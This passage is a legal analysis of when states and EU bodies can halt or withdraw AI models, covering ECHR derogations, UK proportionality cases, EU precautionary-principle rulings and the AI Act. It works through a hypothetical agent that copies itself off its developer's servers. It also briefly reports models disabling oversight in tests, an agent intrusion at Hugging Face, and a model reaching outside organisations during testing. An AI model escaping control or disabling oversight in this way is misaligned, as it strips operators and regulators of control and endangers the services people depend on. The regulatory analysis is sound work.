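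Another Turkish case, *Pişkin* (2020), concerned a man dismissed from his job under an emergency decree. Turkish judges had the power to review the grounds for his dismissal but did not seriously examine his arguments. The European Court of Human Rights held that the derogation did not excuse this failure either. A company challenging an emergency halt order could rely on this ruling if judges simply repeated the minister's reasons.

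The court has also held governments to the emergency they notified. The *Guide sur l'article 15 de la Convention européenne des droits de l'homme* (2025), a newer French edition of the guide, describes *Domenjoud v France* (2024). France had derogated to prevent further terrorist attacks, then confined a man to his home to prevent possible violence around a climate summit. France had not convincingly connected him with terrorism, so the derogation did not cover his confinement. If a government derogated because of AI attacks on hospitals, it could not use that derogation against a developer whose model had no connection with those attacks.

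During the Covid-19 pandemic, ten states derogated and most others, including Britain, imposed restrictions without doing so. Greene (2020) argued that lockdowns were almost exactly what Article 15 was for, and that governments that did not use it risked making exceptional powers normal. The court has said little about this. In *Terheş v Romania* (2021), the court did not examine Romania's derogation because the applicant complained only of a loss of liberty, and it found that the lockdown had not amounted to one.

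Greene's concern would apply to a long shutdown of many AI services, which might otherwise come to look like ordinary regulation, but less to an order to disconnect one server.

### Why most halt orders need no derogation

Before considering a derogation, the Strasbourg court checks whether the Convention's ordinary articles already permit the measure. They will often permit a halt order. Companies have a right to the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions, but states may control the use of property in the general interest. Freedom of expression includes receiving and passing on information, as many chatbot users do. States may limit this freedom by law if necessary for purposes such as national security, public safety or the prevention of crime.

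A derogation would matter more if the government wanted to detain a developer's engineers without charge, or to keep the company out of court, than if it only ordered an AI system halted. The right to liberty, which a halt order does not restrict, allows detention only on a fixed list of grounds, and a general danger to the public is not one of them.

Without a derogation, the government has to show that its order is proportionate. In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a case about sanctions on Russia, the UK Supreme Court restated the four questions that British judges ask:

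1. Is the aim important enough to justify interfering with a fundamental right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without compromising the aim?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the rights of the individual and the interests of the community?

Judges answer these questions for themselves, so their review is stricter than a test of whether a minister acted rationally. They still give ministers a wide margin on national security, where the government has expert advice and secret information. They need less help to judge how badly an order harms a company or its customers.

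Proportionality can also affect which evidence counts. The Supreme Court considered everything available at the time of the hearing, including reasons ministers developed after they first imposed the sanctions. A minister who disconnected an AI agent on early evidence could therefore defend a continuing order with later test results, if the minister had kept the order under review. The court dismissed both appeals.

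### Singling out one company

*Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013) is the most useful British precedent for an order against a single AI developer. In October 2009 the Treasury ordered everyone in Britain's financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of its alleged links with Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the order was irrational and disproportionate.

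The majority accepted the danger. Lord Sumption thought the consequences of nuclear proliferation "quite serious enough to justify a precautionary approach" (quoted by UK Human Rights Blog, 2013). But any international bank might unknowingly help to finance a weapons programme, and the Treasury could not explain why it had cut off Bank Mellat while relying on milder measures for comparable banks. It had told Parliament that the bank had particular problems with its internal controls, then dropped that argument in court. The four dissenting judges thought there were good reasons not to cut off every Iranian bank.

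A British version of the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be open to the same objection if it also left alone models with comparable hacking abilities. The minister would need evidence that the halted models were different, such as weaker safeguards or a much greater ability to complete an attack. The ruling would not require the minister to stop every dangerous model on the same day, but the minister would need a reason for starting with a particular one.

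Bank Mellat also won, by six votes to three, because the Treasury had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government must normally consult the target before making such an order, unless a statute excludes this or consultation would be impractical or defeat the order's purpose. An escaping AI agent might well justify an exception, especially if it could read its developer's email. A safeguards dispute that had already lasted for weeks would be a weak reason not to consult the developer.

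### Blocks that reach too far

Several Strasbourg cases on internet blocking deal with harm to people who were not the target. In 2009 a Turkish court ordered officials to block a website that insulted the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. Officials said they could do this only by blocking all of Google Sites, the service that hosted it. The wider block also cut off a student's academic website. In *Yıldırım v Turkey* (2012), the Strasbourg court found a breach of freedom of expression. Turkish law did not clearly authorise such a broad block, and the Turkish judges had not considered whether a narrower one would work.

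The court ruled against Turkey again in *Cengiz v Turkey* (2015), because the law did not allow officials to block all of YouTube over some of its videos. *Kharitonov v Russia* (2020) is closer to the problem of a shared data centre. Russian officials blocked a website by its IP address, which also blocked an unrelated site at the same address. Russian law did not require them to check who else used the address. Under these rulings, a government closing a data centre to stop one AI agent would need a law that clearly allowed this, and would first have to examine the effect on other customers.

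In *Engels v Russia* (2020), a Russian court had banned information about tools for getting around internet filters because people could use the tools to reach extremist material. The European Court of Human Rights compared this to restricting photocopiers because someone might copy extremist texts. A developer could make the same argument if a government halted a general-purpose model because some customers misused it. The comparison is weaker for an agent that attacks computers without instructions, because a person decides what a photocopier copies.

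Customers may find it harder to bring a complaint than developers or hosting companies would. In *Akdeniz v Turkey* (2014), the court rejected a complaint from a user of two blocked music websites, partly because he could easily find music elsewhere. Someone who can switch to another chatbot may lose for the same reason, but a hospital that depends on one model to schedule patients has a stronger case.

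### The copied agent under the Convention

At stage A of the copied-agent example, the unexplained transfers do not threaten the life of the nation, so Britain could not derogate from the Convention. It would not need to, because an order to preserve logs and answer questions would interfere only slightly with anyone's rights. An order to shut down the developer's service would be very hard to defend while a faulty backup job could still plausibly explain the transfers.

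An emergency is conceivable at stage B if tests show that the agent could disable essential services across the country. Lord Hope's reasoning would help the government, because such an attack might come without warning. But the fourth feature from the *Greek Case* would still be a problem if the hosting company could isolate the server under ordinary law.

The proportionality test is much easier to meet. Disconnecting the copy serves public safety, directly addresses the danger and does little harm, since the developer never wanted the copy to run and no customer relies on it.

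At stage C, the failure of one water utility would be serious, but it would probably not threaten the organised life of the country, or even of a region, unless it lasted or spread. Ministers could still justify wider searches for other copies without a derogation. They would find it harder to justify withdrawing the model from all customers, because that would not stop the escaped copy. Evidence that the developer's other agents were likely to escape in the same way would link the withdrawal to the danger, but ministers would still have to weigh that danger against the harm to hospital patients and explain why they had left similar models in service.

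## How much evidence of risk do EU courts require before precautionary action?

The precautionary principle in EU law lets authorities act against a risk before science has fully established it. The EU treaties mention the principle only in connection with the environment, but judges have extended it to human health and food safety.

An authority needs a statute that lets it ban or suspend a product, and the precautionary principle then affects how strong its evidence must be. The leading cases concern beef, antibiotics, pesticides and maize. In most of them, as with AI, there was a plausible route to serious harm, but experts could not say how likely the harm was.

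### Mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, first appeared in British cattle in 1986. On 20 March 1996 the British government's scientific advisers reported ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, in people under 42. They had no direct evidence of a link with BSE but thought a link was the most likely explanation. Two days later the EU's veterinary committee concluded that nobody could yet prove that BSE passed to humans. On 27 March the European Commission banned Britain from exporting cattle, beef and many products made from them to anywhere in the world.

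In *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998), the Court of Justice of the European Communities upheld a ban on British beef exports imposed over mad cow disease. Britain had argued that its own controls had already made the risk negligible. The court held that when a risk to health is uncertain, EU institutions need not wait to act until its "reality and seriousness" become "fully apparent".

The Commission's evidence was stronger than that principle suggests. The court considered the link between the two diseases "probable", and the human disease had no cure. Unannounced inspections from May 1995 had found a significant proportion of British slaughterhouses breaking the rules. Britain also had no system for tagging cattle and controlling their movements, so nobody could be certain that a calf's mother was free of BSE. The ban was temporary, and the Commission had promised to review it after further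 study.

### Pfizer and the antibiotic in animal feed

For years farmers had put low doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin in feed to make animals grow faster. A Danish government laboratory warned that bacteria in livestock could become resistant to it and to related drugs, the streptogramins, and that the resistance could spread to people. Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed, even though the laboratory accepted that there was no acute threat because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins.

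The EU's expert committee on animal nutrition thought the Danish data did not justify banning the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed. In July 1998 it found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and said a full risk assessment would have to wait until someone had measured how much resistance passed from livestock. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats, which the committee dismissed in one sentence. In December 1998 the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed throughout the EU.

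Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the court to annul the ban, complaining that the Council was demanding proof of "zero risk". In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance agreed that zero risk was not a lawful standard, because nobody can prove that an antibiotic in feed will never do harm. But it also ruled out a "purely hypothetical approach" based on "mere conjecture" (English text quoted in Segnana 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). The scientific data must adequately support the existence of a risk, even if they do not prove it.

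The judges divided risk assessment into two tasks. Politicians decide what level of risk is unacceptable, considering how severe, lasting and reversible the harm would be. Scientists then identify the hazard, describe its characteristics, assess people's exposure to it and estimate the risk. Their advice must be excellent, independent and transparent. If the data are too poor for a full assessment, the authority may still act, at very short notice if necessary, but it must assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow.

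The probability of harm that triggers precautionary action is separate from the standard of proof for showing that probability. If ministers decide that even a 1 per cent chance of losing an important antibiotic is unacceptable, they don't have to show that the loss is more likely than not, but they do need objective scientific support for thinking that the chance is at least 1 per cent.

In complex scientific matters, the court also applies an undemanding standard of review, looking only for a manifest error, a misuse of powers or a clear excess of discretion. Because judges defer so much on the substance, they pay more attention to whether the authority examined all the relevant facts carefully and impartially.

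The court held that an institution may depart from its experts' conclusions but must explain why, with reasoning of at least the same scientific quality. It rejected the Council's argument that nothing the committee wrote could influence the Council's position. The Council had nevertheless met this requirement because it relied on parts of the committee's analysis. The committee shared the general concern about resistance genes in animals and had never ruled out their transfer to people.

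Pfizer lost, though the court applied the rules more leniently than it stated them. Segnana explains that the court did not accept the committee's dismissal of the rat study as a proper scientific opinion, because the committee gave no reasons. The Council should normally have obtained a proper opinion, but the court found exceptional circumstances because the institutions already knew enough to judge the study. In a parallel case brought by Alpharma, nobody had asked the committee for an opinion on the banned drug, bacitracin zinc. According to the court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the institutions could rely on what they knew about other antibiotics of the same class.

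The ban also stayed in force throughout the litigation. In 1999 the court's president refused to suspend it, because the risk could not be ruled out and the consequences for public health could be very serious, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

### Pesticides

The *Gowan* case of 2010 concerned fenarimol, a fungicide that some scientists suspected of disrupting hormones. The Commission approved it for only 18 months and a short list of crops. The question could not yet be settled because international bodies were still developing the tests for hormone disruption. The Court of Justice upheld the restrictions, holding that authorities may act when studies are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise but real harm to public health remains likely if the risk materialises. They must first identify the possible harm and assess it using the most reliable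 data available.

*Bayer CropScience* (2021) concerned two neonicotinoid insecticides already on the market. The Commission restricted them in 2013 after the European Food Safety Authority found risks to bees and gaps in the data. EU pesticide law let the Commission review an approval if new knowledge indicated that a substance no longer met the safety criteria. The Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal and accepted that the Commission could act before scientists had filled every gap.

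In 2018, however, the General Court, as the Court of First Instance is now called, annulled most of the Commission's restrictions on fipronil, another insecticide, because the Commission had not assessed the likely costs and benefits of acting compared with doing nothing. The court required this assessment in addition to evidence of danger.

The precautionary principle can also count against an approval. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* treats the principle as an inner limit on the EU institutions' broad discretion. In 2007, for example, the Court of First Instance annulled the approval of the weedkiller paraquat after Sweden challenged it.

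### National bans on authorised maize

The courts were much stricter when member states tried to ban a genetically modified (GM) maize, MON 810, which the EU had authorised in 1998. France suspended its planting in 2007 and 2008. EU law allowed emergency measures where it was "evident" that an authorised product was "likely to constitute a serious risk" to health or the environment. Monsanto argued that France had exceeded its powers.

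In its 2011 judgment (available on BAILII), the Court of Justice read those words to mean a significant risk that clearly jeopardises health or the environment. The state must establish that risk with new evidence based on reliable scientific data. As in *Pfizer*, it cannot rely on untested assumptions, and its assessment must be as complete as the circumstances allow. An Advocate General, who advises the court's judges, had suggested that the probability of harm must be significant but need not be calculated precisely.

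In April 2013 Italy sent the Commission studies by two Italian research institutes and asked for an EU-wide ban on growing MON 810. The Commission replied that Italy had not shown any urgency, but Italy banned the crop in July anyway. Two months later the European Food Safety Authority reported that it had found no new scientific evidence to justify emergency measures. Italian prosecutors meanwhile charged Giorgio Fidenato and two other men with growing the maize.

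As a fallback, Italy argued that the precautionary principle allowed the ban even if the risk was not evident and serious. General EU food law permits provisional measures when an assessment identifies possible harm but "scientific uncertainty persists", which is a much lower threshold. In *Fidenato and Others* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Italy could not use this threshold to avoid the stricter rule for authorised GM products. The principle can help judges interpret that rule but cannot relax it. In *Emergency Measures Against GMOs Between Harmonizing and De-harmonizing Trends*, Corcione (2018) considers that the ruling confirmed the earlier strict interpretation.

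### Why the threshold differs

The court's main explanation in *Fidenato* was that MON 810 had already passed a safety assessment, whereas general food law also covers food that nobody has assessed. The authorisation is already a precaution, so a state needs new evidence of risk to override it.

That explanation is incomplete, because virginiamycin and the neonicotinoids were also authorised products. It also matters who acts. The Council and the Commission choose an acceptable level of risk for the whole EU, while a state that bans an authorised product within its borders departs from a common decision and divides the market. GAVC Law's *Now you see me, now you don't* (2017) therefore explains *Fidenato* through pre-emption, meaning that EU legislation had already set the limits within which member states could act.

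The evidence required also depends on the wording of each statute. The pesticide law required indications that a product no longer met the criteria, while the GM law required an evident and serious risk. Legislators can change such a threshold, as they did in 2015 when they allowed member states to ban growing GM crops for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without proving a danger.

The EU does not generally require a frontier model to obtain a safety authorisation before release, so a developer could not rely on an earlier approval as Monsanto could. But *Fidenato* would still matter, because the EU AI Act sets its own conditions for restricting a model, and a regulator could not use the precautionary principle to bypass them.

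### A warning from titanium dioxide

The most important recent ruling concerns the quality of a scientific assessment rather than the precautionary principle itself. The case involved titanium dioxide, a white pigment found in products such as paint, medicines and toys. Following a French proposal and an expert committee's opinion, the Commission classified certain powder forms as a suspected carcinogen. A key study had found tumours in rats that inhaled the dust. The manufacturers disputed, among other things, how the committee had calculated the overload in the rats' lungs.

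The General Court annulled the classification of titanium dioxide in 2022, finding a manifest error in the assessment of the study's "reliability and acceptability" (Agence Europe, *EU Court of Justice annuls contentious classification of titanium dioxide*). An Advocate General advised reversing that judgment (Mondaq, *Titanium Dioxide*), but the Court of Justice upheld the annulment on 1 August 2025. The Court of Justice held that the General Court had exceeded the limits of its review but was right that the committee had not considered every relevant aspect of the study (eco-INSTITUT, 2025, quoting the court's press release).

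Bailleux thinks the ruling shows that the Court of Justice is reluctant to carry out a genuine review for manifest error. The line it drew is thin, because a judge has to understand a calculation quite well to know that the experts left something relevant out of it. Regulators cannot rely on judicial deference to protect an assessment that overlooks a known weakness in its main study.

### Is loss of control more than a hypothetical risk?

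EU courts have applied the precautionary principle to health and the environment, so an AI agent that might disable hospitals would fit the existing cases. Judges would have to extend those cases to cover an agent that threatened only banks or company secrets.

A regulator assessing the risk that an AI agent escapes its operators' control could follow the four steps in *Pfizer*. It would first identify the behaviour that creates the risk, such as the agent copying itself or hiding its actions. Second, it would test when the behaviour appears and how capable the agent is. Third, it would check which systems the agent can reach. Finally, it would estimate the likelihood and severity of harm and state how uncertain those estimates are.

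Experts disagree widely about how likely a serious loss of control is. An authority could still act, since the scientists in *Pfizer* disagreed too. But a survey in which experts give probabilities from 1 to 50 per cent would be poor support for a ban, because an authority has to check whether its advisers' reasoning is complete, consistent and relevant, and a bare number gives no reasoning. A short report that explains its evidence and records minority opinions would be stronger support in court. Independent evidence would also be difficult to get, because outside testers would need access to the developer's model and logs.

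The laboratory evidence in *Pfizer* closely resembles current AI evidence. Danish scientists had shown resistance passing between bacteria *in vitro*. The EU committee called the experiment artificial because the scientists had used a single strain as both donor and recipient, and had chosen it for its readiness to exchange genes. It thought the results indicated, at best, the highest possible rate of transfer. The court answered that the committee had not ruled out transfer under normal conditions.

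A similar complaint applies to the artificial experiments in which AI models disabled their oversight mechanisms. Under *Pfizer*, the risk would probably count as more than hypothetical, because testers have observed the behaviour. But the Council in *Pfizer* also had other studies and reports from several scientific bodies, so the case does not show that one artificial experiment is enough. After the titanium dioxide ruling, a regulator relying on such an experiment would be unwise to omit how strongly the testers prompted the model or how many attempts failed.

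After the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, which happened outside the laboratory, it would be very hard to call an agent's escape mere conjecture. The intrusion would still be weak evidence that a model unrelated to OpenAI's poses the same risk. *Alpharma* suggests that a regulator could extend a finding of risk to models that share the relevant properties, such as the same weights or similar training, but it would have to show why those properties matter.

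### Can precaution forbid everything?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and elsewhere that the strong form of the precautionary principle is paralysing. If any action that might cause serious harm is forbidden until somebody proves it safe, most regulation is forbidden too, because regulation also creates risks. A ban on a pesticide may reduce harvests, and a ban on a medicine may leave patients untreated. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks, usually new or vivid ones, and ignore others.

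The objection applies to a halt order. Stopping a model that can find software flaws might prevent an attack, but it might also take a tool away from the people who repair those flaws. If hospitals rely on the model, a sudden halt could injure patients. A regulator that considered only the danger of leaving the model running would be making the mistake Sunstein describes.

EU law partly answers Sunstein's criticism, because its version of the precautionary principle is weaker than the one he attacks. In *Pfizer*, the court rejected zero risk as a goal. In its 2000 guidance, the Commission accepted that authorities should examine the costs and benefits of both action and inaction, and it lost the fipronil case for failing to do so. An authority may still act when nobody can reliably quantify the risk, so the principle remains somewhat different from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

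Philosophers have tried to say when precaution is justified. Stephen Gardiner (2006) defends a narrow principle that people should avoid the worst outcome if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they would gain by taking the risk, and could not accept the outcome they face. Daniel Steel (2015) proposes a consistency test, under which a version of the precautionary principle that justifies a precaution must not also prohibit it. Sunstein also accepts a form of precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

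These replies work better for some halt orders than for others. Disconnecting an escaped copy that no customer uses does little harm, and officials can usually reverse it, so Sunstein's objection is weak in that case. Withdrawing a widely used model takes away benefits that its users do care about, which makes Gardiner's second condition hard to meet, and a patient's death during the halt would be as irreversible as anything the agent might do. Officials would then need evidence about the dangers of both halting the model and leaving it running.

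### The copied agent and the precautionary principle

EU authorities could not order the shutdown of the British server in the copied-agent example, but they might want to restrict the same model in European hospitals. The precautionary principle would help them only if a statute gave them the power to impose the restriction.

At stage A, the logs are real data, but they do not show that the agent copied itself. Without earlier tests suggesting it might, withdrawing the model from hospitals would rest largely on conjecture. Demanding the logs and an independent opinion would be much easier to defend.

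The confirmed copy at stage B is new evidence about the same model the hospitals use. It would support temporary limits on what the hospitals' agents could do, such as blocking their access to outside servers while investigators worked. A complete withdrawal would have to be weighed against the harm to patients, and would be hard to justify if the limits were likely to work.

At stage C, the BSE ruling would help the authorities most. Britain's advisers had no direct evidence that BSE caused the human disease and relied on the lack of a credible alternative, but the court still upheld a broad temporary ban. If investigators had ruled out a broken pump and other ordinary causes, they could probably treat the copy as the likely cause of the water failure without final proof. The authorities would still have to explain why the model might behave the same way in a hospital, where it has different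 instructions and access to different systems.

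## When can the EU AI Act be used to restrict or withdraw a model?

In the copied-agent example, European hospitals use a scheduling system that runs on the developer's model. The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into other companies' products. National regulators can order an AI system off the market, but only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can order the withdrawal of a general-purpose model.

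The AI Office can supervise a system as well as its model if one company makes both. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a recent amendment expanded the office's enforcement role. Under Article 88, national regulators can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model.

### National powers over AI systems

Article 79, in the European Commission's online text, requires a national regulator to investigate an AI system if the regulator has "sufficient reason" to consider that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act takes the meaning of "presenting a risk" from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, under which a product presents a risk if it has the potential to cause more harm than is reasonable and acceptable in normal or foreseeable use. A regulator therefore doesn't have to wait for an injury, but it must accept some potential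 for harm. For example, it would probably have to accept a scheduling system that occasionally booked a patient twice, but not one that silently dropped cancer referrals.

The Act does not define "sufficient reason". Since the standard applies only to opening an investigation, a credible complaint or a worrying test result should be enough to meet it. The standard is probably no stricter than "reasonable grounds to believe".

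To order a withdrawal under Article 79, the regulator must also find that the system breaks the Act. The regulator then gives the company responsible at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company does not, the regulator must take provisional measures, which can include a ban in its own country. These take effect at once, but regulators in other EU countries and the Commission have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the system too.

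An objection starts the safeguard procedure in Article 81, in which the Commission decides whether the national measure was justified. Suppose that on 1 March 2028 a regulator gives a company the full 15 working days to act. The company does nothing, so on 22 March the regulator bans the system and notifies the other regulators. They can object until 22 June. If one does, the Commission must rule by 22 September, and the ban stays in force in the first country during this time. If the Commission upholds the ban, every member state must act against the system. Otherwise, the first country must lift the ban.

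Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. The regulator must require the company to remove the danger, and the Commission reviews that decision. This power suits AI well because a system can pass every required test and later behave in a way nobody tested for. But it applies only to high-risk systems, a category that covers certain regulated products and listed uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure.

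### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

For now, national authorities have little to enforce. The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The leasing industry federation Leaseurope lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

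The procedures in Articles 79 to 82 started in August. But a recital to the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), applies them to high-risk systems, prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules, such as failing to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The high-risk duties do not yet apply, so a regulator can hardly find that a system breaches them. The regulator might still use the 2019 regulation, which requires a product that poses a serious risk to be withdrawn or recalled if no milder measure would work. It is uncertain how well that power fits a scheduling service delivered online.

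Many countries were also slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point, although the deadline was August 2025 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business news service Yicai).

### From an alert to a measure against a model

The Omnibus did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2026. The Act places its strictest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against intruders and report serious incidents. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models and could spread widely and seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its developer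 used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it.

An investigation may start with the Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. Suspicion is a low standard of proof, but the suspected risk must be concrete, so a general worry about powerful AI is not enough. The alert must give facts and reasons. It also needs the votes of a simple majority of the members, or 31 of the 60, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

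The Commission can act without an alert. Under Article 91 it can demand a developer's documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The Commission set out the details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Evaluators can ask for the weights, the source code and the machines the model runs on, with as much access as the developer's own staff have. They can also require the developer to turn off logging that would reveal what they are testing. These are strong powers for a regulator that would otherwise depend on the developer's evidence, but the AI Office needs staff to use them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according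 to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### Does withdrawal need less evidence than mitigation?

The European Commission's online text of Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative;
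- measures to mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting the supply of the model on the EU market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Although the article refers to requests, the Commission can fine a company that refuses. The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

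A "serious and substantiated concern" requires more than an expert's hunch, however serious the feared harm, but less than proof. For example, if evaluators found that a model copied itself in 3 out of 100 realistic trials, that would substantiate a concern, even though the model would be unlikely to escape on any given occasion.

Article 93 sets no evidential test for withdrawing a model. Read literally, it requires the Commission to evaluate a model before requesting a new safeguard, but allows the Commission to have the model taken off the market without an evaluation. The Commission could argue that the legislators omitted the test deliberately, since they included one for safeguards. It could also argue that an evaluation may take too long in an emergency.

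A developer would answer that the most drastic measure cannot require less evidence than the others. It could also cite Recital 164, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, which presents restriction, withdrawal and recall as ways of enforcing the developer's obligations. On that reading, the Commission would have to show a breach, not just a danger. The recital supports this reading but does not settle the question, because a recital can help judges interpret an article but cannot add a condition to it.

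No court has ruled on what the Act requires before the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model. Judges would probably not require an evaluation in every case, because the Commission might need to withdraw a model whose developer refuses to let anyone evaluate it. But if the Commission acts on the ground that a model is dangerous, they would probably require something close to a serious and substantiated concern. They could base that requirement on proportionality or on the rule in *Pfizer* against acting on mere conjecture.

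The standard of review would also matter. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that even when EU judges look only for a manifest error, they must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion.

It is also unclear what recalling a model would involve, because the Act defines recall only for AI systems. For those, it includes disabling a system that customers already use. A developer could do much the same to a model on its own servers by closing customers' access, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

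### How quickly could the Commission act?

The Act sets no overall deadline for the sequence of alert, information request, evaluation and measure, and each step could easily take weeks. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. This may be quicker than litigation, but it only works if the developer is willing to negotiate.

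Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the 2019 market surveillance regulation. They normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear them afterwards. A withdrawal under Article 93 could therefore happen within days if the Commission already had its evidence.

The July implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings that may end in a fine. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a "prima facie finding" that the developer has broken the Act. In *La Cinq v Commission* (1992), a competition case, the Court of First Instance held that such a finding needs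 less certainty than a final decision. The implementing regulation came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

This power has two weaknesses. It requires an apparent breach, so it would not cover a dangerous model whose developer had followed the rules. A developer could also challenge its legal basis. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act do, and the Commission cannot use an implementing regulation to give itself powers that the legislators withheld. The Commission's best precedent is *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases even though the regulation then in force did not mention them.

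### Serious incidents and reporting deadlines

Regulators can act quickly only if they hear about the problem. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
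- serious harm to property or the environment.

An indirect contribution to the harm is enough to meet the definition. The infrastructure test is stricter because the disruption must be irreversible, and engineers can reverse most power cuts and water failures. An agent that copies itself to another server without hurting anyone does not meet the definition unless the copying breaches someone's fundamental rights, for instance by exposing patients' records.

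Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. They must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or sooner for some types of incident. The national regulator must then take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. AI in medical devices is largely exempt because device law has its own reporting rules. Like the other high-risk rules, Article 73 will have little practical effect until December 2027.

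Article 55 separately requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it doesn't specify a number of days. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents does not cover these reports. The deadlines are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply with the Act.

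| Event | Article 73: high-risk systems | Code of Practice: models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

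The Code's five-day deadline largely fills the gap for escaped agents, at least for developers that have signed the Code. Under both schemes, a developer can send an incomplete report and add to it later.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic later said that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Article 93 does not limit withdrawal to extreme cases, so Regnier's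 remark suggests more caution than the wording requires.

OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. In early December, the Commission said that it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission has not announced the withdrawal or restriction of any model under the Act.

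The incidents exposed a possible gap in the Act, which does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The Commission maintains that a developer's duties to manage systemic risk cover a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, who sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built around when a company puts something on the market.

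The Commission has a reasonable argument that a developer planning to sell a model in the EU must manage its risks beforehand, because some of them arise during training. That argument might support a fine for poor risk assessment, but it is much weaker support for withdrawal, because a model that is not yet on the market cannot be withdrawn from it. If a developer can avoid an order by testing a model internally before release, the Act is weakest at the stage where several of the known incidents began. The exemption for testing before release would not protect a model already on sale.

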